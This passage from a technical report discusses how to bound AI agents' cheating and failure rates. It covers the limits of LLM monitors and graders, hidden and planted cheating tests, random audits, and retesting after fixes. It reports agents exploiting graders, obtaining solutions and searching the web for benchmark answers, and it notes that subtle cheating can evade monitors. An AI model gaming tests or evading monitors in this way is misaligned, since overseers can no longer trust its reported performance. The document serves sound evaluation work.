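The known failures may also be easier to catch than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. It estimated how many cases this monitor misses by testing it on examples people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. That caution is right, because cheating subtle enough to escape both the people and the monitor would not appear among the examples. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files with human review. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. A high s measured on unambiguous cases may not hold for ambiguous ones.

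Agents can also mislead the grader. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found cases where agents had exploited the grading or obtained the solutions. These failures look like successes, so the grader may catch a smaller share of a capable agent's failures than of the planted ones.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that software can detect cheating automatically, without relying on a person's or a model's judgement. This should bring s close to 1 for the planted opportunities, but a limit from such tests covers only those kinds of cheating.

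Another option is to check a random part of the work that the grader passed. Vaid used a detector to flag possible cheats, then had language models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. False alarms make a system look worse than it is, and a second reading can remove them. Missed failures are a greater danger for an upper limit, and only checking unflagged work can find them. If a grader passes 1,000 results and a perfect reader finds no failures in a random 100 of them, the upper limit on missed failures is about 3% of the passed results. Without a known value of s, only the 100 results that someone read provide evidence for this limit.

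### Changed models and reused tests

A limit applies only to the version that the developer tested. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated at a rate of 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Two Gemini 4 models released six days apart, Hydrogen and Neon, had rates of 18.6% and 8.0%. A limit for one member of a model family can therefore be badly wrong for another. Changing the instructions, tools or safeguards around a model can also change its failure rate, as the added sentence did in Vaid's experiment. The developer should therefore record the whole configuration and keep it fixed.

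After a change, the most straightforward approach is to draw a new sample and start the count again. If that is impractical, the older results could inform a Bayesian prior, but the developer then has to justify how much weight those results still deserve. A few tests of the new version are not enough to justify it, because a version whose failure rate had risen to 5% would still pass all 20 of 20 tests 36% of the time.

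Suppose a system fails six of 300 tests. The developer corrects the six failures and runs the same 300 tests again, and all of them pass. This does not give a 1% limit on the failure rate, because the developer chose the corrections to suit those tests.

How much the fix helped depends on whether the failures had a common cause. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If the six failures were all of different kinds, the estimate is 6/300, or 2%. That is about the original failure rate, so fixing all six may have left the rate almost unchanged. If all six were the same kind, the estimate is zero, and the fix may have removed most of the problem. In either case, only new tests can provide a limit. A developer who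 repeats the cycle of fixing and testing has to allow for the extra chances to pass, as with repeated code runs.

The old tests still show whether the corrections work and whether the change has broken anything else, but they become less informative if the answers leak. NIST recounts that the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. Performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. But a developer can still adjust each new version until its score on the same hidden items improves, so a certification test needs items that have not influenced any earlier version.
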